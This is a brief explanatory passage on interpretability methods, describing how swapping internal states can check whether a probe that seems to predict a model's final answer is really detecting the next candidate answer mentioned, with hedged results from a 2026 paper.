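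A swap can also test whether a probe that seems to predict a model's final answer is really detecting the candidate answer the model is about to mention. The two can be confused because a model reasoning in writing may mention several candidates before settling on one. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping in a state from a different candidate often changed the next mention, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. This was an exploratory follow-up to a planned experiment that had failed its validity check, and no limit was set in advance for what would count as no effect. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about whether the model uses the swapped state to reach its final answer.
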